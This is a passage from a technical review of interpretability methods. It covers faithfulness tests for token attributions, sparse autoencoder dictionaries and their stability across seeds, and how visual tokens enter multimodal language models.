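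A real attribution method could come close to this because embeddings differ in length. Suppose randomisation leaves the embeddings intact but makes the gradient random, with independent entries of standard deviation 1. The absolute value of gradient times input then averages about 0.8 times the embedding's length, which is 2.4 for an embedding of length 3 and 0.8 for one of length 1. If unimportant words tend to have short embeddings, as Sundararajan and colleagues argue, words that look important would get larger attributions even in a scrambled network. We don't know whether this happens in practice, and a check that keeps the attributions' signs would not detect it.

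### Planting a known answer

Planting a shortcut in a dataset, as Bastings and colleagues did, provides a known correct attribution, which real predictions lack. They added synthetic examples that made each dataset 20% larger, and built each shortcut from tokens that appear nowhere in the original data so that no ordinary text could contradict the shortcut. Introducing a new feature like this is easier with text than with images, because new tokens can always be added to a vocabulary.

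The resulting models were right at least 99.7% of the time on test texts whose label depended only on the planted tokens, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points on average for any dataset and type of model.

Bastings and colleagues planted single tokens, ordered pairs of tokens, and a token that counts only when another special token is also present. The table gives the planted tokens' share of the top-ranked positions in full film reviews. LIME, the last method, masks random sets of tokens thousands of times and fits a linear model to the network's outputs.

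| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

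(Integrated gradients used the mask token as its baseline on BERT and the unknown-word token on the LSTM.)

On the LSTM, all four methods find a single planted token every time, so that test doesn't show which is better. With an ordered pair, gradient times input does slightly better than the others and gradient length does worst. With a token in context, gradient times input does worst. On BERT, gradient length does best on both two-token shortcuts.

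A good result therefore applies only to the kinds of model and shortcut tested. All the shortcuts here depend on particular words, and Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once. They chose word-based shortcuts partly because even a simple grammatical rule would be hard for a person to recognise from a dozen highlighted words.

### Removing words

Deletion tests need no planted cue, so researchers can run them on any prediction. On an image, they grey out or blur the regions with the highest attribution scores and record how quickly the network's output score falls. A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the training data, which may cause part of the fall.

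Text has the same problem. A grey square mostly just hides part of an image, but removing a word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as removing "not" from "the film is not good" does, or break its grammar, as removing "film" does.

There is no standard way to remove a word from a model's input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that read images and text, blurs image regions but replaces question tokens with the padding token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets token embeddings to zero, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. Shilpika and colleagues note that many implementations substitute a token instead of deleting one, to keep the input length stable. Faithfulness scores from these procedures are not directly comparable.

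Some tests also let the attribution method influence how much text the model receives. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. In a ten-word text, this test keeps an average of six words for a method whose scores average 0.6, and three for a method whose scores average 0.3. The first method may do better only because the model receives more of the text.

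Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average reaches a set target. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53, and their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, average 0.7. When the amount of text kept was equalised this way, no method was consistently best at finding words that are enough to preserve the prediction. The correction doesn't make the inputs more natural, because the dropped words still become zero vectors.

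### ICE

A model's score will usually fall when most of its input disappears, whichever words they are. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random sets of the same number of tokens. They keep the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, change the rest and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

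Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. The explanation's win rate is the share of 50 random token sets that it beats. A random choice of tokens would achieve a win rate of 50%.

A model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for a positive review, compared with 0.50 for empty input. The explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The test either deletes the other tokens or replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out any on a list of words that suggest a label.

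| | Deletion | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text the model reads | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retained signal | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The retained signal halves even though the explanation, the model and the prediction are the same in both columns. Basu and Chakraborty call the explanation faithful under deletion and only weakly faithful under replacement, although 68% is above the 60% threshold they set for "faithful".

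The full study covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: judging short review sentences, judging full film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. It tests two kinds of attribution, the gradient and the model's attention weights averaged over all layers. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
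| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, whether a sentence follows | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether a sentence follows | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek, short review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1, full film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The largest gap is 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, and replacement on full reviews. They suggest that deleting most of a long review badly degrades the input, whereas replacement preserves its length.

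Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random tokens. Fourteen of these used gradients, often doing worse because they gave the highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence, such as "a". Nine of the 18 win rates were within five points of 50%, and many of the study's confidence intervals are about that wide, so some of these explanations may be no worse than chance. The others include GPT-2's gradients on the sentence-pair task, which had a win rate of 29.5%.

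That figure also depends on the prompt. Across three wordings of the instructions, the win rate of GPT-2's gradients on this task ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. GPT-2 got only about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing among three labels, so these were attributions for guesses.

Replacing words with the padding token, as some studies do, may be a particularly poor test for models like GPT-2. On GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% when the other words were deleted but 13.4% when padding tokens replaced them. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the lower rate to degenerate outputs and use masking only for models like BERT.

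They also compared the top tokens with the words that people had marked as the reason for the correct answer. For three models and both kinds of attribution, the overlap between the two correlated with the win rate at less than 0.04. The samples were too small to rule out a correlation of about 0.1, but even that would be too weak to make overlap much use as a test. A method that behaves like the list of sentiment words could match people's choices well and still give no information about the model.

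### Removing reasoning steps

The same comparison works for the sentences a model writes before its answer. A preliminary test on 50 school mathematics problems used ICE to measure how much the answer of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model depended on those sentences. Removing tokens gave a score of 0.13 and removing whole steps gave 0.80, so the score depends on the size of the pieces removed as well as the way of removing them.

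Random controls matter here too. Basu and Chakraborty compared their verdicts with those of ERASER, an older benchmark that uses raw scores, across 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The verdicts differed in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For Llama-70B on commonsense questions, the raw score was 0.95 out of 1, but the win rate was 19%.

In a larger study, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, the same researchers, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), removed single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models and asked for the answer again. On mathematics problems, removing a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 87.5% of the time and GPT-5.4's 8.8%. A single sentence on its own was enough to recover GPT-5.4's answer in 80.3% of cases and o4-mini's in 1.7%. They call reasoning decorative when no step seems necessary and the reasoning doesn't improve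 accuracy.

Low necessity has other possible causes. If two sentences make the same point, removing either one changes nothing, and a capable model may work out a missing step again. One of the study's experiments fits this explanation. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on artificial reviews with a single cue, but 35% of the time on those with conflicting cues. The test shows which sentences a model can do without, but the model may still have used some of them.

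### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

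With a single input, completeness fixes the score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

- $f$ rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and keeps rising.
- $g$ rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the input, and keeps falling.

Both inputs score 1. Slightly increasing the input raises the output of $f$ but lowers that of $g$, so a positive score doesn't even show whether the output will rise or fall.

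The theorem extends this to any two behaviours near the input that a user might want to tell apart, provided that the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks are. For any rule that draws a conclusion from the scores alone,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

in the worst case, where sensitivity is the rate of correct alarms and specificity the rate of correct all-clears. Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1.

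Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for continuous inputs but say the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few values. For example, a score for "good" relative to a mask token doesn't constrain what the model would do with "great" or "bad" in the same position.

Attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, and integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests were about single pixels and none of the experiments used language models, so they provide little evidence about how often attributions are misleading on text.

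Despite the theorem, attribution works for linear models, and plain gradients reliably describe the effect of very small changes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, likewise find that common explanations become informative only under added conditions. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. Gradients don't do this when the model could be computing any differentiable function.

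One can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Specific questions about text can require far fewer runs. Checking whether the answer changes when "very" replaces "not" takes one extra run, although trying every token of a 256,000-entry vocabulary in that position takes 256,000.

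### A testing procedure

The following steps apply to an attribution method that someone intends to use on a particular language model.

1. Write down what the scores are supposed to show, such as which words the answer depends on or what would happen if one of them changed. Fix the output, the baseline and the prompt wording before looking at any highlights.
2. Randomise the model's layers from the top down and compare the scores with the originals, both with and without their signs. If they hardly change, try a second task before rejecting the method.
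3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on data with a planted shortcut of the kind under suspicion. Include a shortcut that needs two tokens, and confirm that the copy relies on it while the original model is at chance.
4. Keep the top-scoring tokens and change the rest, once by deletion and once by replacement. Compare the result with at least 50 random sets of the same size. With 500 texts, this takes about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one consumer graphics card for the models in ICE.
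5. Read a sample of the altered texts for lost negations, broken grammar and replacement words that suggest an answer. If deletion and replacement disagree, report both results.
6. Before relying on a claim about one word, swap that word for several plausible alternatives and run the model on each version.

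## Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations, which are continuous in both language and vision models, so discrete tokens don't interfere with its training. Researchers have SAE results for both kinds of model, but the two fields seldom measure the same thing.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of latent activations $z$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

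$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP have 49,152 latents for activations of 768 numbers.

With that many directions, countless combinations give the same $x$, so accurate reconstruction alone would not make the latents meaningful. The standard training loss therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the latent activations (the L1 norm):

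$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The first two together reconstruct $x$ with activations of 3 and 4, which sum to 7. The third reconstructs $x$ alone with an activation of 5, so the penalty favours the single latent.

The penalty also makes activations too small, which is called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the third latent has an activation of 4.5 instead of 5, because the last half unit would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. The top-k SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents. If the encoder's rows equal the three directions, the encoder computes activations of 3, 4 and 5, and with $k = 1$ the SAE keeps the 5 and reconstructs $x$ exactly. Its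 drawback is that it uses the same number of latents for every input, however simple or complicated the input is.

Other variants change the same step. Gated SAEs compute separately which latents are active and how strongly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the two variants above. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries, so that the first few latents must give a usable reconstruction on their own.

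### Where the input comes back

Discrete tokens become a problem again when researchers try to interpret a latent. A direction in a 768-dimensional space has no label, so researchers have to infer its meaning from inputs that activate the latent. In a language model those inputs are token sequences, so the difficulties with prompt search and automated descriptions apply here too.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that images are easier than text because a picture can activate a unit by itself, while a word needs its surroundings to have a clear meaning. This holds for a vector that represents a whole image, but it is less true of patches, whose meaning can depend on the rest of the image. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports one latent in DINOv2 that is active on barbers but not their clients, and another that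 is active on the shadows of dogs. Someone who saw only the active patch might well label the second latent "dark ground".

Pictures can also lead to a wrong label. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP latent that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a latent that was active on the same Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly were of lamps. If they had tested it only on pictures of Brazil, they would have had no reason to doubt the label "Brazil".

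### Active latents per token and per patch

Joseph and colleagues report that SAEs on GPT-2 Small use 12 to 74 active latents per token, while the SAEs they trained on CLIP use 500 or more per patch with similar reconstruction quality. They conclude that vision models have less sparse representations than language models.

Their own tables mostly give higher numbers. For SAEs trained on patches alone, the average is between 758 and 1,008 in eleven of the twelve layers. For SAEs trained on every position, including the class token (an extra position whose vector represents the whole image), it ranges from 718 to 2,068 at the ends of the layers.

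The exception among the patch SAEs averages only 89 active latents. Its penalty coefficient was 10<sup>-4</sup>, whereas in the other eleven layers it was at most 3 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Those eleven SAEs therefore had very little pressure to be sparse, and they explain 99% of the variance in the activations, while the sparser one explains 72%. A count of active latents means little without the share of variance they explain, and both depend on the penalty coefficient the researcher chooses.

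SAEs from a later study fill in the middle of the range. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained L1 SAEs on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and captions:

| Model and SAE | Active latents | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP patches, eleven layers | 758 to 1,008 | 99% |
| CLIP patches, the layer with the strongest penalty | 89 | 72% |
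| CLIP class token, top-k | 64 | 84% to 96% |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 89.5% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 90.4% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 76 | 95.5% |

The last row is close to the top of the GPT-2 range. Li's SAEs are small and were trained on only 4,000 images, which may make reconstruction easier, but the result suggests that reconstructing vision activations doesn't take 500 latents at every layer. In these SAEs, the layer seems to matter as much as the type of input.

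Joseph and colleagues also propose correcting for the number of positions each model reads. CLIP divides an image into about 50 positions, and GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, which is within the language range. Dividing the figures in their tables by 20 gives 37 to 49 for the patch SAEs outside the exceptional layer, and up to 101 for the SAEs trained on every position.

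The division compares the total for one image with the total for one full GPT-2 context. The context length is arbitrary for this purpose, since 1,024 tokens is only the longest text the model accepts. A context twice as long would halve the corrected figure for CLIP without any change to CLIP. Patch size is equally arbitrary. With patches of 16 pixels instead of 32, the same image has 196 patches, and the divisor falls from about 20 to about 5. Nobody knows how far the number of active latents per patch would fall with smaller patches.

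An image patch holds much more raw data than a text token. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, or 24,576 bits, and may show parts of several objects. Picking one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 16 bits. Deeper in the network, the vectors for both also contain information from other positions, so the raw sizes exaggerate the difference. Still, there is no reason to expect a patch to need as few latents as a token, so needing more doesn't show that the method works worse on images.

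### Whether language latents are more monosemantic

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) make the best-known numerical comparison in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text as input, and scored the latents that respond to both. At layer 15, average monosemanticity was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text, which they take as a sign that monosemantic concepts are inherently harder to learn in vision.

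The score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which designed it for images. A separate encoder turns every image into an embedding, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$. The latent's activations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are $a_n$ and $a_m$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images excite the latent:

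$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The paper prints the number of pairs as the denominator, but that would put every sparse latent near zero, and its scores reach 1.00.)

If a latent has an activation of 1 on each of two pictures of parrots and 0.5 on a picture of a ruler, the three pairs of pictures have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5.

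For images, the score agrees fairly well with human judgment. In 1,000 comparisons, people chose which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, and 79.0% of their choices matched the score. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two sets had almost equal scores to 93.5% when their scores were far apart.

The gap between latents and ordinary neurons is harder to interpret because part of it probably comes from the scoring formula. The best neuron in each tested CLIP layer scored 0.01, while the best latent in an SAE with no more units than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86. After rescaling, an ordinary neuron has a positive activation on nearly every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of all images. A sparse latent avoids this because it is zero on most images, whatever it responds to.

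Liao and colleagues applied the score to text by embedding the active words as well, using an encoder called SigLIP 2 for both. That makes the two columns look comparable, but three things differ:

- **The starting point.** Two unrelated texts may be much more similar in the embedding space than two unrelated images, and the study gives no score for random pairs.
- **The material.** The texts are one-sentence captions that a single model wrote, and a latent for "Big Ben" can be active on the same two words every time. No two photographs of the tower are identical.
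- **The selection.** The researchers chose images partly by how well the active patches fit a coherent region, and texts by activation alone. This should raise the image score if it has any effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that random pairs of texts have a similarity of 0.8 and random pairs of images 0.2. On a scale where a random pair scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, text scores (0.869 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.35 and images score (0.492 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.37, so the difference nearly disappears. The real figures may be quite different, but the unscaled gap between images and text stays between 0.36 and 0.38 in all four layers that Liao and colleagues tested, which is what a fixed offset between the two embeddings would produce.

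Comparisons within one modality don't have this problem. Liao and colleagues trained a version of the SAE that penalises a latent for being active in several separate regions of a picture and rewards it for covering one region fully. At layer 15, its image score was 0.518, compared with 0.492 for the ordinary SAE. The overlap between a latent's active patches and the best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, partly because the same clustering of patches defined the regions in both training and testing. The examples do show a real defect in ordinary SAEs, such as a latent for a park bench that is also active on the grass around it.

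### The same dictionary twice

A latent is a doubtful finding about a network if it disappears when researchers retrain the SAE. They usually test this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and looking for each latent's closest match in the new dictionary.

On language models, many SAE latents don't recur when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier result on Llama 3 8B in which two SAEs had only 30% of their latents in common. They trained top-k SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds and called a latent stable if the SAEs from both other seeds contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents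 at $k = 256$ had almost stopped activating, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

The share of latents that recur across seeds also varies with dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across seeds for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest also had twice as many active latents. The largest dictionary still had the most recurring latents, 17,856. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that frequent and clear latents tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially. The rare latents may be the ones an investigator is looking for.

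Vision models have the same problem. Fel and colleagues matched the dictionaries of different runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarity over the pairs. These are their results for DINOv2:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

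They interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive and half are new. But every latent shifting partway could give the same average, so the 0.54 in this table and the 64% on Pythia don't measure the same thing. The L1 SAE is more stable than the top-k SAE here, and Lim and colleagues cite the same ordering for language models.

The archetypal SAE in the last row restricts where a direction can go. Fel and colleagues group all the activations into 32,000 clusters, take the centre of each and build the dictionary from these centres:

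$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are the centres. Each row of $W$ has non-negative entries that sum to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of the centres, and $\Lambda$ allows small departures from these averages. An ordinary SAE lacks this constraint and can place a direction anywhere, including where no activation lies. The constraint is not specific to images.

Some of the stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the code that Fel and colleagues print, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary, whatever their seed. Li cites later work that traces the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialisation and to the metric. Stability also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, since one that never changed during training would score 1.

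Fel and colleagues have separate evidence that their directions are better. They made collages of four objects each, so they knew which objects were present, and checked whether some latent could signal each one. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the top-k SAE 81%.

Li tested whether a latent and its match from another seed have the same effect on the network's output. He subtracted the latent's contribution from every position of a layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the match. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions.

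Similar directions were necessary but not sufficient. In the first of these settings, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both agreed well still failed. Two latents can add the same direction to the activations but be active on different parts of the picture.

The dictionary with the lowest pass rate also had the most active latents, 552 per position. On Pythia, stability likewise fell as $k$ rose. The parallel is only suggestive, because layer and dictionary size vary along with density in the vision study. Still, it is a reason to compare vision and language SAEs at similar densities before concluding that either is more stable.

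It may be better to match subspaces across training runs than single latents. According to Li's summary, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that subspaces recur across seeds where individual latents do not. For example, two directions at right angles span a plane, and rotating both by 45 degrees within that plane gives another pair that spans it. One run could learn the first pair and another run the second, and both would describe the same plane.

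This doesn't support claims about a particular latent. Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. Among the pairs with poorly matching directions, the combination succeeded for at most 11 in any setting, so the other dictionary usually couldn't reproduce a latent's effect even with all its latents combined.

Retraining several times takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of instability in a single run. Contrary to their expectation, latents whose directions had close neighbours in the same dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. A classifier that used this closeness and five other statistics from one run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. Matched pairs of stable latents were mostly active on the same tokens, so the latents with close neighbours were not simply being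 matched to any nearby direction.

### Latents that are active all the time

Some latents are hard to describe because they are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines latents active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers had suspected these dense latents were accidents of training.

To find out where dense latents come from, researchers removed the subspace that these latents span from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The density therefore comes from the language model's activations.

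Many dense latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. ReLU prevents latents from being negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative.

Several latents have a clear function. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. One raises the probability of tokens that begin with R, which make up 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most. Others regulate how uncertain the model's next prediction is. The passages where such a latent is active share no topic, so reading them would reveal little.

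Another group of latents seems to change meaning with context. One opposite pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along this pair's direction and had a language model judge which side the continuation resembled. The judgements were unclear 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has found. If the meaning of these latents really does depend on what a text is about, no fixed label could be right, and the labelling problem would come from the role of context rather than the discreteness of tokens.

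The 10% threshold for dense latents does not carry over well to vision. In Li's SAE for layer 6 of DINOv2, 552 of 6,144 latents are active on a typical position, so the average latent is active on 9% of positions, compared with 0.8% in the Pythia SAEs with $k = 64$. A latent in the DINOv2 SAE could therefore count as dense while being active only slightly more often than average.

### Dictionaries of networks that learned nothing

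Randomising the weights was an early check on saliency maps for image networks, and it is just as revealing for SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested Pythia models of many sizes and found that, in many settings, SAEs score about as well on random networks as on trained ones, both for reconstruction and for automated descriptions. McCann cites this result.

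A network with random weights still receives real text, and different tokens still produce different activations. An SAE can therefore find a direction for a frequent word. A description such as "the word 'the'" would be accurate for that direction, but it would not be evidence of anything the network learned in training.

*SAEBench* (2025) ran the same control on layer 10 of Pythia-1B with a wider set of measures. The trained model's SAE scored only slightly better than the random network's on automated descriptions, but much better on most other measures, especially sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a text. The random network did better on one measure, but that comparison is unreliable because its classifiers started from a much lower accuracy. Whether the control exposes a problem therefore depends on the measure, and a good description score is weak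 evidence that a latent belongs to the trained network's computation.

The vision studies instead randomised the dictionary and left the network intact, as in Li's comparison with random directions. Olson and colleagues counted SAE latents in DINOv2 that respond to nearly all the ImageNet classes in some wider category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. They found 479 among 491,520 latents, compared with 6 among as many random directions. The SAE clearly does better than chance, though only about one latent in a thousand qualifies. This control can't show how many such latents an SAE would learn from a DINOv2 with random weights, which would be the counterpart of Heap and colleagues' result.

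### Whether the latents are useful

A simple probe is a linear classifier trained directly on a network's activations, and it takes far less compute to train than a dictionary. If latents describe what the network represents better than the activations do, a classifier trained on latents should do at least as well as the probe. SAEBench's comparison with a random network doesn't settle this, because both sides used an SAE.

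Olson and colleagues made the direct comparison on image encoders. They trained one linear classifier on each encoder's ordinary output and another on the SAE's latents, both with ImageNet photographs, and tested them on four further collections. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Encoder and input to the classifier | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
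| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, ordinary output | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2, latents | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP, ordinary output | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, latents | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet, ordinary output | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet, latents | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

The latents do better than the simple probe in 7 of the 15 comparisons and worse in 8. For ResNet they are worse in every column. Olson and colleagues emphasise the gains, which for DINOv2 appear in four of five columns, but the largest difference in the table is DINOv2's loss of almost nine points on artworks. The SAE learned its dictionary from photographs, so it may have had no good directions for paintings and cartoons.

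The latents also give the classifier eight times as many inputs, which might alone explain the gains. But an SAE trained without the sparsity penalty gave about the same results as the ordinary output, which suggests otherwise. Olson and colleagues concede that more tuning might have improved the simple probes. This evidence doesn't justify choosing an SAE over a linear probe just to classify images.

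The stronger case for SAE latents is that they let a researcher discover a concept without choosing it in advance, as a probe requires, and then test it by editing. To change one latent and leave the rest of the activation alone, Stevens and colleagues encode $x$, keep the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, change the latent, decode, and add $e$ back before running the rest of the network. If they didn't add $e$ back, a change in the output could come from the SAE's errors rather than from the edit. They report that changing latents for bird markings alters the predicted species in the expected way, and that they could suppress "sand" in a scene while the network still recognised everything else.

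Edits also work when a language model takes the encoder's output as input. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* set single latents in CLIP to a high value while LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP as its image encoder, named the content of a blank white image in one word. The similarity between that word and the images that most activate the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names average 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the edits moved the similarity from about a quarter to three quarters of the way between those averages.

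Replacing activations with their reconstructions sometimes even improves a vision model. Joseph and colleagues found that doing this in one layer of DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, reduced the loss from 1.885 to 1.869, and they suggest that the SAE removes noise. For CLIP, the gains are too small to interpret. Its loss in their tables is 6.762, close to the 6.908 that comes from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes, so the loss would change little whether an SAE was good or bad.

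## Interpreting models that read images and text

A chatbot that accepts pictures runs words and image patches through the same transformer, so the architecture no longer differs between the two kinds of input. However, an interpretability tool made for words can give wrong results on the vectors that come from an image.

### How an image enters a language model

A common design joins a vision encoder, such as CLIP, to an existing language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the projector converts these vectors to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, go into the same sequence as the embeddings of the user's words, and the language model processes that sequence.

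Developers can train the projector on captioned images and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged. The projector can be as simple as a single matrix. The training rewards good captions but doesn't require a visual token to match a row of the embedding matrix. Visual tokens therefore resemble the free embeddings that made Gemma 2 2B reply in German, in that the language model can use them even though they don't correspond to any word.

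### Describing visual tokens in words

Researchers have mostly used two tools to describe visual tokens in words. Embedding lookup returns the vocabulary entries whose embeddings are most similar to the visual token. The logit lens multiplies the visual token's activation by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses at its last layer to score possible next tokens, and returns the highest-scoring entries.

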